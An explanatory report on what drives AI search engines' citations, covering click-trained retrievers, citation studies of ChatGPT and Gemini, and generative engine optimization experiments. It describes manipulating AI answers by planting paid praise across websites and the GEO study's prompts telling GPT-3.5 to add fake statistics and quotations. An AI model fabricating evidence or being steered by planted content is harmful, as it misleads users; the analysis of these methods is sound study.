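Data on what people do after clicking, such as quick returns to the results, might catch a page that doesn't live up to its title. Using logs from the Czech search engine Seznam, Vonášek, Straka and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of behavior with human judgments of how useful a page was for a query in *CWRCzech*. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.134 for clicks and 0.142 for time spent on the page, with missing times replaced by average values. A formula that combined clicks, time and rank reached 0.146. Reading time therefore adds only a little. It should also be better at catching pages that disappoint readers than pages that deceive them, because a reader who believes a page's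 made-up test figures has no reason to leave early.

The limited input to these models can make the problem worse. Adobe's retriever uses only a help page's title and short description. Vonášek and colleagues give their models the address, the title and an extract of at most 230 characters. The Octen study represents each page by its address and up to five of the queries that most often led to it, with none of the page's content. Such models have about as much information as a searcher has before clicking, so they couldn't detect an invented test result on the page even if the labels rewarded doing so.

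Xiaohongshu's retriever reads the full content, but Huang and colleagues gave the title extra weight because titles are what users mainly see in the results. Without that weighting, the share of test queries for which the retriever found the right page among its top 50 fell from 35.7% to 25.7%, and its scores agreed less well with expert reviewers' ratings of satisfaction and relevance. So titles carry information about what a page is useful for, as long as their writers aren't trying to mislead anyone.

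### Clicks on health questions

Position and titles affect clicks on any topic. Beliefs matter too, because people may choose the result that agrees with what they already think. Ryen White of Microsoft studied this for yes-no health questions in *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013). He surveyed searchers, had people label what a search engine returned, and analyzed its logs on a large scale. He judged accuracy against physicians' consensus answers.

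Searchers favored yes answers more than the physicians' answers justified. The search engine's results also leaned toward one answer, usually yes, whatever the truth was. About half of the answers people settled on were wrong, which is roughly what random guessing would produce on yes-no questions.

The 2013 findings show a bias in the searchers and a bias in the results, but they don't establish that the first caused the second, which could have arisen without it. A loop is plausible, in which people click the "yes" pages, the engine learns to rank them higher, and the next searcher sees more of them. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, a later article about how beliefs change during a search, warns that belief-driven choices can skew machine-learned rankings when an engine adds them up across many people.

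In *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, White and his co-author looked for other causes inside the search engine. They found significant bias in the indexed pages, and that specific ranking signals and query terms supported this bias and could make results less accurate. If more web pages say that a treatment works than say that it doesn't, a search engine will tend to return pages saying it works, even if the engine has never recorded a click.

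These studies predate AI search engines and examined lists of links. The most recent follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Online Health Search* (2021), used data shared by White and his colleague Ahmed Hassan, so it isn't a fully independent replication. The half-wrong figure comes from a set of health questions on one search engine more than a decade ago, so quoting it as the error rate of search today would be a mistake.

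### The case for clicks

Clicks can be useful as training data because people don't click at random or only by position. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked searchers' eye movements and compared their clicks with human relevance judgments. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Clicks are hard to interpret as judgments of a single page's relevance, but preferences between pages inferred from clicks were reasonably accurate on average.

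*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found that both position and relevance affected clicks on randomly shuffled lists of recommended documents. Users clicked more near the top. But the click rate at a given rank was 29% higher on average when the item there was the one the ranking algorithm had scored as most relevant, so users were evidently reading the list.

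The other argument for training on clicks is scale. Vonášek and colleagues' collection contains 100 million query-page pairs, including 27.6 million with clicks. They trained the same models on click data and on a smaller human-labeled set, then tested both versions on nearly 50,000 pairs that at least two paid annotators had rated for usefulness. The test score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when useful pages appear near the top of the first ten results.

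| Type of model | Trained on human labels | Trained on click data |
|---|---|---|
| Dual encoders (three models) | 62.1 to 64.1 | 68.0 to 69.9 |
| Cross-encoders (three models) | 65.2 to 68.1 | 67.5 to 70.1 |

For one of the cross-encoders, it took about 20 million click records to match a million human labels. A single record therefore carries very little information, which fits the correlation of 0.13, but a search engine collects records as a by-product of running and has to pay for every label. The comparison somewhat favors clicks, because the click data and the test contained only informational queries, while the human-labeled set also covered other kinds and had only one person judging each pair. But models that learned from clicks first and human labels second also did slightly better on a test with all kinds of queries, so the benefit doesn't come only from the similarity between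 the click data and the test.

The annotators judged whether a page was useful for the query, and nobody checked the pages against an independent record of the facts. The study shows that clicks can replace ordinary relevance labels, which is a strong result, but it didn't test whether a retriever trained on clicks would rank an honest purifier test above a fabricated one that looks equally useful.

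The gains on health searches have a similar limit. After fixing the negatives, Hofstätter and colleagues used a cross-encoder to reorder BM25's results. The new order improved on BM25 by 100% for frequent queries, 66% for moderately common ones, and 50% for rare ones, which make up 83% of searches on Trip. This suggests that what a model learns from clicks also helps with queries that have little click history, which probably include many sub-queries. But the test counted clicked pages as the right answers, so a model that put exciting but wrong health pages first would also score well if searchers kept clicking on them.

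Adobe's experiment comes closest to testing whether the final answers were correct. Product experts wrote reference answers to 137 questions about Acrobat, and GPT-4 rated how closely each system's answers matched them on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.72 with the click-trained retriever, 0.70 with the best of the three off-the-shelf retrievers, and 0.17 with no retrieval. Most of the benefit came from having any decent retriever. The click-trained retriever's small advantage over the others could come from the clicks or just from training on Adobe's own material, which the others hadn't been trained on. Adobe also writes most of the pages in its index, so its retriever rarely has to choose between an accurate page and a false one that attracts clicks, which is the main difficulty on the open web.

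### Faults that don't need clicks

Retrievers also pick bad pages for reasons largely unrelated to clicks. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz and colleagues compared the scores retrievers gave to two documents for the same question. For "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", for example, one document contained the evidence and the other did not. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the relevant material early on, or matched the question's wording literally, and these advantages could outweigh the presence of the answer.

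A two-line page reading "Which air purifier removes smoke best? See our guide to the best air purifiers for smoke" has all three advantages. The laboratory's report might name the best machine on page nine, in a section about particle clearance rates. A dual encoder represents each document as one vector, which tends to lose details like a single sentence on page nine. The retriever could rank the two-line page first even if nobody had ever visited it.

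Contriever, which Fayyaz and colleagues give as an example of this type of model, was originally trained to match pieces of text cut from the same document, without any data from searchers or their clicks. Faults like these can therefore appear in a retriever trained without engagement data, so finding them in a commercial search engine wouldn't show that clicks caused them.

Click training could still make some of them worse. Yue and colleagues found that people were drawn to attractive titles in tests that put matching words in bold, so click records probably already favor literal matches. A retriever trained on those records would favor the two-line page for two reasons. To measure how much the clicks contribute, researchers could train the same retriever twice, once on clicks and once on whether its pages led to correct answers. They could then count how often each version ranks the foil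 above the evidence.

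## What decides which pages live AI search engines cite?

Live AI search engines mostly cite pages that rank high in their own searches. Among pages of the same website, features that consultants recommend, such as a frequently asked questions (FAQ) section, make little visible difference. Pages that closely match the question rank higher, but this explains only a small part of the ranking. Nobody outside the companies can see whether clicks explain some of the rest.

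The most detailed evidence comes from Chen and Koudas, who collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations between June 24 and September 21, 2026. Every day they sent the same questions to small models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through the companies' APIs. They asked 651 questions about home internet in the United States, where a few big brands dominate, and 55 about proposal-writing software for architects, engineers and builders, which comes from many small vendors. Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its home internet answers, so the results are mainly about ChatGPT and Gemini. Chen and Koudas run the platform that collected the answers. The questions were written for organizations that use the platform and cover what companies want to be found for, which may not be typical of what people ask.

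An answer alone isn't enough to tell why an engine cited a page, so Chen and Koudas used four methods. They compared pages from the same website to separate the page's effect from the website's. They replayed the questions through the APIs and recorded the engines' searches and, for ChatGPT, the ranked list of pages returned. They checked which brands and websites the models already had information about without searching. Finally, they gave the models fixed sets of sources and changed one thing at a time, such as the order of the sources or the brand names.

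### Why FAQ blocks seem to work

Suppose a famous retailer and an obscure review blog each have 100 pages about air purifiers. The retailer has put FAQ blocks on most of its pages, and the blog on only a few. In this invented example, the average number of citations per page is:

| | With an FAQ block | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 9 (80 pages) | 10 (20 pages) |
| Blog | 2 (20 pages) | 3 (80 pages) |
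| Both websites together | 7.6 (100 pages) | 4.4 (100 pages) |

On each website, pages with an FAQ block have one fewer citation than pages without one. When the websites are combined, the pages with an FAQ block have 73% more citations, because most of them belong to the famous retailer. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

On the real web, Chen and Koudas similarly found FAQ blocks on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. The table shows how many more citations each recommended practice was associated with in the home internet data. Structured data is code that labels a page's contents for machines.

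| Practice | Comparing pages across websites | Comparing pages of the same website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the effects across websites are statistically significant, but none of those within websites are. FAQ blocks showed the same pattern for software questions, with 22.5% more citations across websites and 1.9% fewer within them.

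Comparing pages within one website can't show the effect of an FAQ block that appears on every page, and many companies build their pages from shared templates. So the result doesn't prove that FAQ blocks are useless, but it does undermine success stories based on comparisons between websites. One example is *The Fan-Out Effect*, a report by AirOps, which sells tools for visibility in AI search. ChatGPT cited 38.5% of the pages with structured data and 32.0% of those without, and AirOps concluded that the markup seemed to help independently. It had checked that the two groups were similar in length, headings and website authority, but it hadn't compared pages within a website.

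Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion about FAQ blocks from a separate dataset of about two million citations. The citations came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, all in answers to questions about business software. Among pages on the same website, neither FAQ blocks nor page speed had a clear effect. Unlike Chen and Koudas, they found that faster pages had fewer citations when they compared pages across websites. They attribute this to big established brands, which have slow pages and many citations. This pattern plausibly differs between markets, which is another reason to distrust comparisons across websites.

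Moore and Dunne work for Discovered Labs, which runs a benchmarking platform for companies that want more AI citations. This makes their negative result on popular optimization advice somewhat more credible. However, their statistical checks are nearly the same as Chen and Koudas's, so a flaw in those checks could affect both studies.

### What the page's own text adds

To compare pages within a website, Chen and Koudas fitted this equation:

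log₂(1 + citations) = website's baseline + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + remainder

Each website has its own baseline, which accounts for whatever its pages have in common, such as a famous name. Each β measures how citations vary with one feature of the page. A β of 0.19, for example, corresponds to 14% more citations, since 2^0.19 ≈ 1.14.

Chen and Koudas tested 14 features and trusted a result only if it passed five checks, such as holding up when they resampled the pages and having the same direction in different parts of the data. The two features that passed all five measure how well a page matches the questions. Pages whose titles matched a question better by one standard deviation, a typical difference between pages, had 14.1% more citations. A one-standard-deviation better match in the page's best-matching paragraph went with 15.5% more. Length, headings, tables and lists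 had no reliable effect.

Pages whose titles better matched the question got 16.8% more citations from Gemini but no more from ChatGPT, which Chen and Koudas attribute to ChatGPT turning questions into its own searches. Moore and Dunne also found that matching the questions mattered most among the page features. In their data, one standard deviation more word overlap with the questions was associated with about 30% more citations.

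*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on length. The cited pages with the most influence on answers averaged 1,943 words, and those with the least averaged 170. But Zhang, He and Yao measured how much an answer drew on a page after citing it, and a 170-word page has little to draw on. They also didn't control for the website.

How well a page matches a question seems to have more effect on which questions the page is cited for than on how often it is cited. For a given page, Chen and Koudas compared a question it was cited for with one it wasn't, and the first was the better match 88% of the time. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website.

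Luck doesn't explain the rest, since a page's citation count on odd days predicted its count on even days well (correlation 0.82). Pages also tended to be cited repeatedly for the same questions. A page's past citations for a question predicted ChatGPT's later citations far better than the page's match to that question did.

### How much depends on the website?

Studies disagree on whether the website or the page matters more. In the home internet data, only 13% of the variation in citation counts was between websites, and the rest was between pages of the same website. Moore and Dunne write that most of the variation lies between websites, but their figures don't support this very well, since a page's website alone explained 32% of the variation in their data. They also give two different figures, 45% and 39%, for how much their full model explained.

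*I Rank on Page 1* (2026), which looked at 10,293 pages and three AI search engines, reports a much stronger effect. Knowing only the website was enough to rank a cited page above an uncited one 97.5% of the time. Both results can be right, because Chen and Koudas's 13% covers only pages with at least two citations and so leaves out websites that are never cited. They also found that well-known websites had more cited pages, but not more citations per page. A website's standing may therefore help its pages get cited without determining which of them are cited most.

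### The engine's own ranking

The few pages that ChatGPT cited in the replays were usually near the top of its own list. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, 12.2% of those it ranked 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those it ranked 11 to 20. For the software questions, it cited 57.1% of the pages it ranked first and 8.3% of those it ranked 11 to 20.

Chen and Koudas then tested how well rank predicts which pages ChatGPT will cite from a list. On a scale where 0% is no better than guessing, rank alone scored 26.8%. Adding the page's features and its match to the question and the sub-queries raised the score only to 32.5%. Pages with FAQ blocks, author boxes or structured data had slightly lower odds of citation than pages without them at the same rank. Reddit threads had less than a third of the odds of other pages, and pages comparing products had about a third.

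The replays also explain much of the variation in citations that page features couldn't. For each page, Chen and Koudas counted how often ChatGPT had retrieved it and how often it had reached the top five. These two counts explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, compared with 2.8% for page features. When they shuffled the counts among a website's pages, the figure fell to 0.05%, so the method itself didn't create the link. The software questions gave 30% and 10%, but with only 629 pages that difference could be due to chance.

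Part of the 32% follows automatically, because ChatGPT can't cite a page it hasn't retrieved. But the result still means that a page's chances of being cited depend heavily on what happens before the language model reads it, so a publisher who optimizes a page for the model may be working on the wrong step.

It is mostly unknown why the search ranks pages as it does. ChatGPT's order correlated only weakly with the pages' similarity in meaning to the sub-queries (0.20) and slightly less with their BM25 scores (0.08). Chen and Koudas conclude that the ranking reflects signals they can't observe.

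### Does the order of sources change the answer?

A model might cite the page at the top of the list because it is the best page, or just because the model reads it first. To separate these explanations, Chen and Koudas showed the models 8 real sources for each of 100 questions, in 8 different orders, so that each source appeared once in every position. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last, an estimated difference of 17.6 percentage points. Gemini's model cited sources at almost the same rate in every position.

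ChatGPT's small model therefore has a position bias, as people do when they click on search results. This bias explains part of the citation gap between high- and low-ranked pages, but the engine's original ranking still predicted citations after the order was changed.

The bias may be weaker in larger models. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web for answers to 129 everyday questions. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those at rank 5. They then swapped the order of pairs of pages that supported the same fact and had the model write the answer again with everything else unchanged. The higher position raised a page's chance of citation by only 7.9 points, and had no effect in a separate confirmation test. Swapping two pages is a milder change than moving one from first to last, so these results aren't directly comparable with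 the 17.6 points, but they suggest that most of the gap between ranks comes from differences between the pages.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that model size matters. The bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length before answering. But Gemini's model was also small and showed no bias, so size can't be the whole explanation. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave models two sources at a time. According to Selvam and Ghosh's summary, position and relevance mattered most, and formatting mattered very little.

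### Brands the model already knows

ChatGPT's model also uses what it learned about brands in training. To identify the brands each model had learned about, Chen and Koudas asked it for recommendations with search turned off. ChatGPT's model included a brand in its sub-queries 67% of the time if it had recommended that brand for the same question without search, and 11% of the time if it hadn't. At equal rank, the odds of citation were also 1.6 times as high for websites it had named without search.

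The consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan found similar evidence in ChatGPT conversations examined in July 2026. According to Rijo, the first search included a brand that the user hadn't typed in 21 of 27 conversations. Brands included in the searches reached the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. This is a large difference, but the sample is tiny.

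Brand names affect recommendations even when the facts are the same. Chen and Koudas described five products in profiles of equal length and asked the models to rank them, sometimes with the brand names hidden. Because models give slightly different rankings each time, the researchers compared the effect of showing the names with the effect of asking again. Showing the names changed a product's chance of reaching the top three about twice as much as repetition did for ChatGPT's model, and about three times as much for Gemini's. Spectrum, a cable company, lost 33 points with ChatGPT's model when its name was visible, while Google Fiber gained 12. The names of the publishers behind the supporting excerpts had much less effect.

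In another version, the prompt told the model that the names had been assigned at random and meant nothing. The same profile still reached the top three in 80% of ChatGPT's answers under one name and 39% under another. These experiments show that a purifier maker can lose a recommendation because of its reputation in the training data, whatever the retrieved pages say about its product. They measured only recommendations, so they don't show that a famous name earns a page more citations.

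Small vendors depend more on what others write about them. In the software market, ChatGPT's model had information on few of the vendors and rarely included their names in its searches. The odds that an answer would name a software vendor were about 40 times as high when it cited a page on someone else's website that named the vendor, compared with about 4 times as high for home internet companies.

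### How long does a citation last?

ChatGPT often cites different pages when asked the same question again. When Chen and Koudas ran a question twice on the same day, ChatGPT's two sets of sub-queries shared on average only 2.7% of their words or searches, and its cited pages overlapped by 15%. Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT's website the same questions 20 times. More than 40% of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one run, and pages that appeared more often were more likely to be cited. Citations can also vary when the search results stay the same. When Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers from identical material, 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a page changed.

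Averaging over many answers removes much of this noise, but the averages also change over time. Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days of data into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation between a website's pages carried over from one period to another. For ChatGPT, 40% of the variation remained after two weeks and 14% after ten weeks. For Gemini, the figures were 47% and 29%. For Perplexity, none remained after ten weeks.

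Moore and Dunne had the same problem. Their model explained half of the variation in the months it was built on, but less than 2% when used to predict April 2026. Findings about what AI engines cite, including those in these studies, can therefore go out of date within a few months.

### The API, the website and Google's results

Chen and Koudas used a small model through the API, which may not behave like the ChatGPT that most people use. Jiang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with larger OpenAI models run through the API, asking both the same 80 questions 20 times. The API searches found only 23% of the pages that ChatGPT's website cited, and 38% of the sites those pages came from. API results are therefore a poor guide to the exact pages that ChatGPT users see.

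The evidence that rank matters is stronger, but how much it matters is uncertain. For *The Fan-Out Effect*, AirOps put 16,851 questions to ChatGPT through its own interface and found that the share of pages cited fell from 58.4% at the first position to 14.2% at the tenth. Wikipedia was an exception, with 59.2% of its pages cited despite a typical rank of 24. Rank predicted citation much less well in Jiang and colleagues' data, where the website cited about a fifth of the candidates below position 15. They counted citations more broadly, which probably makes low-ranked pages look more successful than they would in the other studies.

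The studies differ most on how much AI citations overlap with Google's results. AirOps's *The Influence of Retrieval, Fan-out, and Google SERPs on ChatGPT Citations* reports far more overlap than Chen and Koudas found. Two academic studies, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), compared Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary links on the same topics.

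| Source of the figure | What it measures | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | Pages retrieved by ChatGPT's small model that are in Google's top 50 for its sub-queries | 3% |
| Chen and Koudas | Pages cited by Gemini's small model that are in Google's top 50 for its sub-queries | 7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pages cited on ChatGPT's website that are in the first five pages of Google results for the question | 6% to 9% |
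| AirOps | Pages cited by ChatGPT that are in Google's top 20 for at least one question or sub-query | 56% |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Websites cited in AI Overviews that are also on the first page of results | Just over 70% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Sources shared by AI Overviews and ordinary results, out of all sources in either | 18% |

Some of the spread comes from how the overlap is counted. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery counted websites, which overlap more than individual pages do. Grossman and colleagues divided the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources in the two lists combined, so with about nine sources in each list, 18% means that roughly three were shared.

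Differences in counting can't easily explain the gap between AirOps's results and those of the two academic studies of ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues left out sub-queries, but Chen and Koudas included them, as AirOps did. The models and questions also differed. AirOps's "at least one query" might even include searches made for a different question, which would inflate the overlap. The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT doesn't simply copy Google's top results, but how closely the two are related depends on the ChatGPT version and the questions.

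### Are the winning pages clickworthy?

An AI search engine that took its pages straight from Google's or Bing's public rankings would inherit any influence clicks have on those rankings. Chen and Koudas found little sign of such copying. Of the pages ChatGPT's model retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 and 99% from Bing's top 30, even for the model's own sub-queries. About half of the pages came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50, so ChatGPT's model and Google often chose different pages from the same websites.

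This doesn't rule out engagement data, because a retriever trained on clicks can return results very different from a public results page. Gemini is the clearest case. Its model searches through Google, yet 93% of the pages it cited were missing from Google's top 50. FastSearch, which grounds Gemini models using a ranking partly trained on clicks, would likely differ from ordinary Search in this way.

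Some of ChatGPT's search results may also come from another company's index. Chen and Koudas found that 7.1% of the pages ChatGPT cited had instructions for OpenAI's search crawler not to visit them. Those pages could have come from an outside index, or the websites may have added the instructions after OpenAI crawled them.

The closest thing to a test of popularity in Chen and Koudas's data uses two rankings of the most popular websites. Websites one standard deviation higher in either ranking had 21% to 30% more citations. Among websites with the same number of cited pages, the more popular ones had 5% to 8% fewer citations. The second comparison may hide a real advantage, because having more cited pages could be how popularity helps.

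Even the first comparison is weak evidence about the effect of clicks, because popular websites also attract more links and press coverage and appear more in models' training data. A better test would use a publisher's own search statistics to compare pages on one website that match the same questions equally well but differ in how often searchers click them. If the pages with more clicks also had more AI citations, engagement data would be a more plausible cause, though those pages might still be better in ways the test didn't measure.

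Chen and Koudas also did not measure how attractive, persuasive or accurate the pages were. Their title score is higher for titles that resemble a question, so "Which air purifier removes smoke best?" would score well whether or not anyone wanted to click it. A page with last year's internet prices could score as high as one with current prices, and a citation from the model would count the same for either page.

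## Does rewriting a page raise its visibility in AI answers?

In laboratory tests, rewriting a page can increase its share of an AI answer. The widely quoted gain of "up to 40%" comes from a 2023 experiment. But such tests usually give the page directly to the language model, so the page doesn't have to appear in the search results first. Later tests with newer models mostly found small gains or none, and the advantage shrinks as competitors copy the method.

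### What publishers pay for

Publishers who want AI citations turn their headings into questions, add statistics and quotations, write "best of" lists and try to get other websites to praise them. Many pay for help. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in January 2026, Christopher Mims described how Evan Bailyn's consultancy, First Page Sage, writes a "brand authority statement" for a client and places it on at least 10 websites, which typically belong to other clients. A hot tub maker might pay to have several company blogs call its tubs "highest-rated for sciatica". According to Mims, those mentions can be enough to make ChatGPT recommend the tubs.

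These statements imitate earned media, since the praise appears on websites that the hot tub maker doesn't own. Nick Koudas told Mims that a model's answers are easier to influence on subjects it has little information about. This fits his and Chen's finding that small software vendors depend on other people's pages much more than famous internet providers do. The method can fail even for obscure companies. One of Bailyn's clients wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, but major media had already covered its origins, and Bailyn couldn't change the answer.

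Bailyn says that 44% of the visits his clients' websites get through links elsewhere now come from AI. A year earlier, 90% came from Google. He sells GEO services, so these numbers need some caution, but the market research company Similarweb also found strong growth. It counted more than 230 million visits from chatbot links in September 2025, three times as many as a year before. This growth explains why companies spend money on GEO, but it doesn't show that the spending works, because chatbots would send more visitors to websites anyway as more people use them.

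Some popular advice has little evidence to support it. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, meant to guide language models to their content. *Generative Engine Optimization*, a reference page kept by a search consultant, cites tracking data from more than three million websites. In the month measured, 97% of these files received no requests from AI crawlers. The advice to add statistics and quotations, by contrast, comes from a published experiment.

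### The experiment behind "up to 40%"

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, collected 10,000 queries from nine sources, including Bing and Google searches, Oxford essay questions and Reddit. For each query, they had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write an answer from the top five Google results, citing those pages sentence by sentence. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again with the other four unchanged. They tested nine rewriting methods on 1,000 of the queries, applying all nine to the same page for each query.

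Their main measure of visibility is the position-adjusted word count. It rewards a page for each word in the sentences that cite it, and gives more weight to sentences near the start:

visibility of page *c* = sum over sentences *s* that cite *c* of [words in *s* × e^(−position of *s* ÷ *N*)] ÷ words in the whole answer

In the paper's notation, *N* appears to be the number of sentences in the answer. If a sentence cites several pages, each gets an equal share of its word count. Aggarwal and colleagues then rescale the pages' scores so that they add up to 100% for each answer.

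Suppose an answer about air purifiers and smoke has four sentences of 25 words each. The first two cite the lively list, and the last two cite the laboratory's report.

| Sentence | Cited page | Words | Weight | Words × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List | 25 | 0.78 | 19.5 |
| 2 | List | 25 | 0.61 | 15.2 |
| 3 | Report | 25 | 0.47 | 11.8 |
| 4 | Report | 25 | 0.37 | 9.2 |

The list has 34.6 weighted words and the report has 21.0, so the list's visibility is 62% and the report's is 38%, although each page accounts for half of the text. If the laboratory rewrites its report and the model then moves one of the report's sentences from third place to second, the report's visibility rises to 44%, a relative gain of 16%, even though the number of words about each page stays the same. The formula does not account for the content of the sentences, so a sentence that criticizes the report counts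 as much as one that recommends it.

Aggarwal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate each citation on seven aspects, such as its relevance, its influence on the answer and how likely a user would be to click it. They rescaled the ratings to match the word count's starting value. Before any rewriting, the chosen pages averaged a share of 19.3%, close to the 20% that each of five equal pages would get.

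| Rewriting method | Average share of the answer | Change in share | Change in GPT-3.5's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% | +28% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% | +23% |
| Make the text more fluent | 24.7% | +28% | +13% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% | +13% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% | +11% |
| Use simpler language | 22.0% | +14% | +6% |
| Use an authoritative, persuasive tone | 21.3% | +10% | +19% |
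| Use rarer words | 20.5% | +6% | +6% |
| Repeat keywords from the query | 17.7% | −8% | +5% |

The "up to 40%" figure is the gain from adding quotations, rounded down. It means an average page's share of the answer rose by about 8 percentage points. The engine had already chosen the page, so the figure isn't a gain in citations, and nobody measured clicks or sales.

Marketing agencies often describe this research inaccurately. Radiant Elephant's *How Adding Statistics to Your Content Produces a 41% Visibility Gain* reports that adding statistics produced the largest improvement, 37% to 41%, but in the main results table, adding quotations raised visibility by 41% and adding statistics raised it by 31%. Seer Interactive's *Generative Search Optimization* describes the measures more accurately, as how much "real estate" a page gets in the results.

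Rewriting a page in an authoritative tone raised its visibility only a quarter as much as adding quotations did. Aggarwal and colleagues call this no significant improvement, although they list the method among the high performers in their table and GPT-3.5's ratings rose by 19%. The tone helped most with debate questions. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick, did worse than leaving the page alone. In a second set of results, in the appendix, it did about as well as leaving the page alone, so the safest conclusion is that it doesn't help.

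The researchers also tested Perplexity on 200 queries. Adding quotations raised a page's share of the answer by about 21%. Adding statistics raised the share by 9% and the page's ratings by 37%. Citing sources raised the share by 11% but lowered the ratings by 23%, so whether a rewrite helped can depend on the measure used.

The consultant's reference page calls the Perplexity test the stronger result because it used a real product. But the test skipped Perplexity's search, which normally determines whether Perplexity reads a page at all. Users can't choose which web addresses Perplexity reads, so the researchers uploaded the pages as files and had it answer only from those.

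### The added facts could be invented

An early version of *GEO* (2023) includes the prompts for rewriting pages with GPT-3.5, which didn't require the added material to be true. The statistics prompt includes the line "Addition of fake data is expected" and calls for compelling figures, "even highly hypothetical" ones. The prompt for citing sources allows invented sources as long as they sound plausible, but also includes an instruction not to mislead the reader. The quotation prompt calls for more quotes "even though fake and artificial".

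The published version leaves out the prompts and refers readers to the project's code. Its appendix has the same results as the early version, so the same prompts probably produced them.

In one of the paper's examples, where the question was whether robots should replace human workers, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. In another example, about Swiss chocolate, the rewrite credited an existing figure to a survey by "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and visibility rose by 132.4%. The paper doesn't report whether the 70% figure or the research group is real, or how many of the experiment's additions were false.

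The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 gave more space to pages with specific-sounding figures and quotations, which is a narrower claim than the advice to "add evidence" implies. The model had only the five pages to check those additions against. The laboratory could have used the method honestly by adding its measurements to the top of its report, but the list's author could also have used it by making up a percentage. The experiment never compared true additions with false ones, so it doesn't show which would have gained more.

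The results could still help an honest publisher. Visibility rose by 28% when Aggarwal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make the text more fluent while preserving the original information. The best pair of methods, improving fluency and adding statistics, beat every method used alone by more than 5.5%, though the team tested pairs on only 200 queries.

### Little effect in a later test

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same methods on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, using two newer models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Half of the test domains involved recommending products and half involved answering questions. The paper also added two methods, one that combines the older rewrites and one that puts a short summary for language models at the top of the page.

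They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite. A gain of 1 means moving from third citation to second, for example. The table shows average gains with GPT-4o-mini.

| Change to the page | Retail | Video games | Books | Web questions | News | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Add statistics | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
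| Authoritative tone | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| More fluent text | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Older rewrites combined | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Summary for language models | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Move to the best position in the model's input | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

In the paper, only 3 of 54 combinations of rewriting method and domain produced a statistically significant gain. The summary helped with retail products and video games, and the combined rewrite helped with retail products. No method significantly helped with question answering, and none helped reliably with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics, which worked very well in 2023, made pages appear later in answers to web questions and debates.

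The average effect can be close to zero even when individual pages are strongly affected. The summary moved 26.2% of retail products up and 12.8% down, and left 61.0% where they were. A seller who tries the method on one product and sees that product rise could easily conclude that it always works.

Moving a page to the best position in the model's input helped far more than any rewrite. Puerto and colleagues conclude that conventional SEO remains essential, but this goes further than their test, because they moved the page themselves and didn't try any SEO technique. Their result shows how much a better search rank would help a publisher who achieved it, at least with a small model like GPT-4o-mini.

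### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they used different measures. Suppose a rewrite makes the model write 50 words instead of 25 in each of the two sentences that cite the report in the air purifier answer above. The report's visibility rises from 38% to 55%, which Aggarwal and colleagues would count as a gain of 45%. Puerto and colleagues would count no gain, because the report is still first cited in the third sentence. Aggarwal and colleagues' 2023 measure is more useful to someone who wants more of the answer to come from the report, while Puerto and colleagues' later measure is more useful to someone who wants to be the first recommendation.

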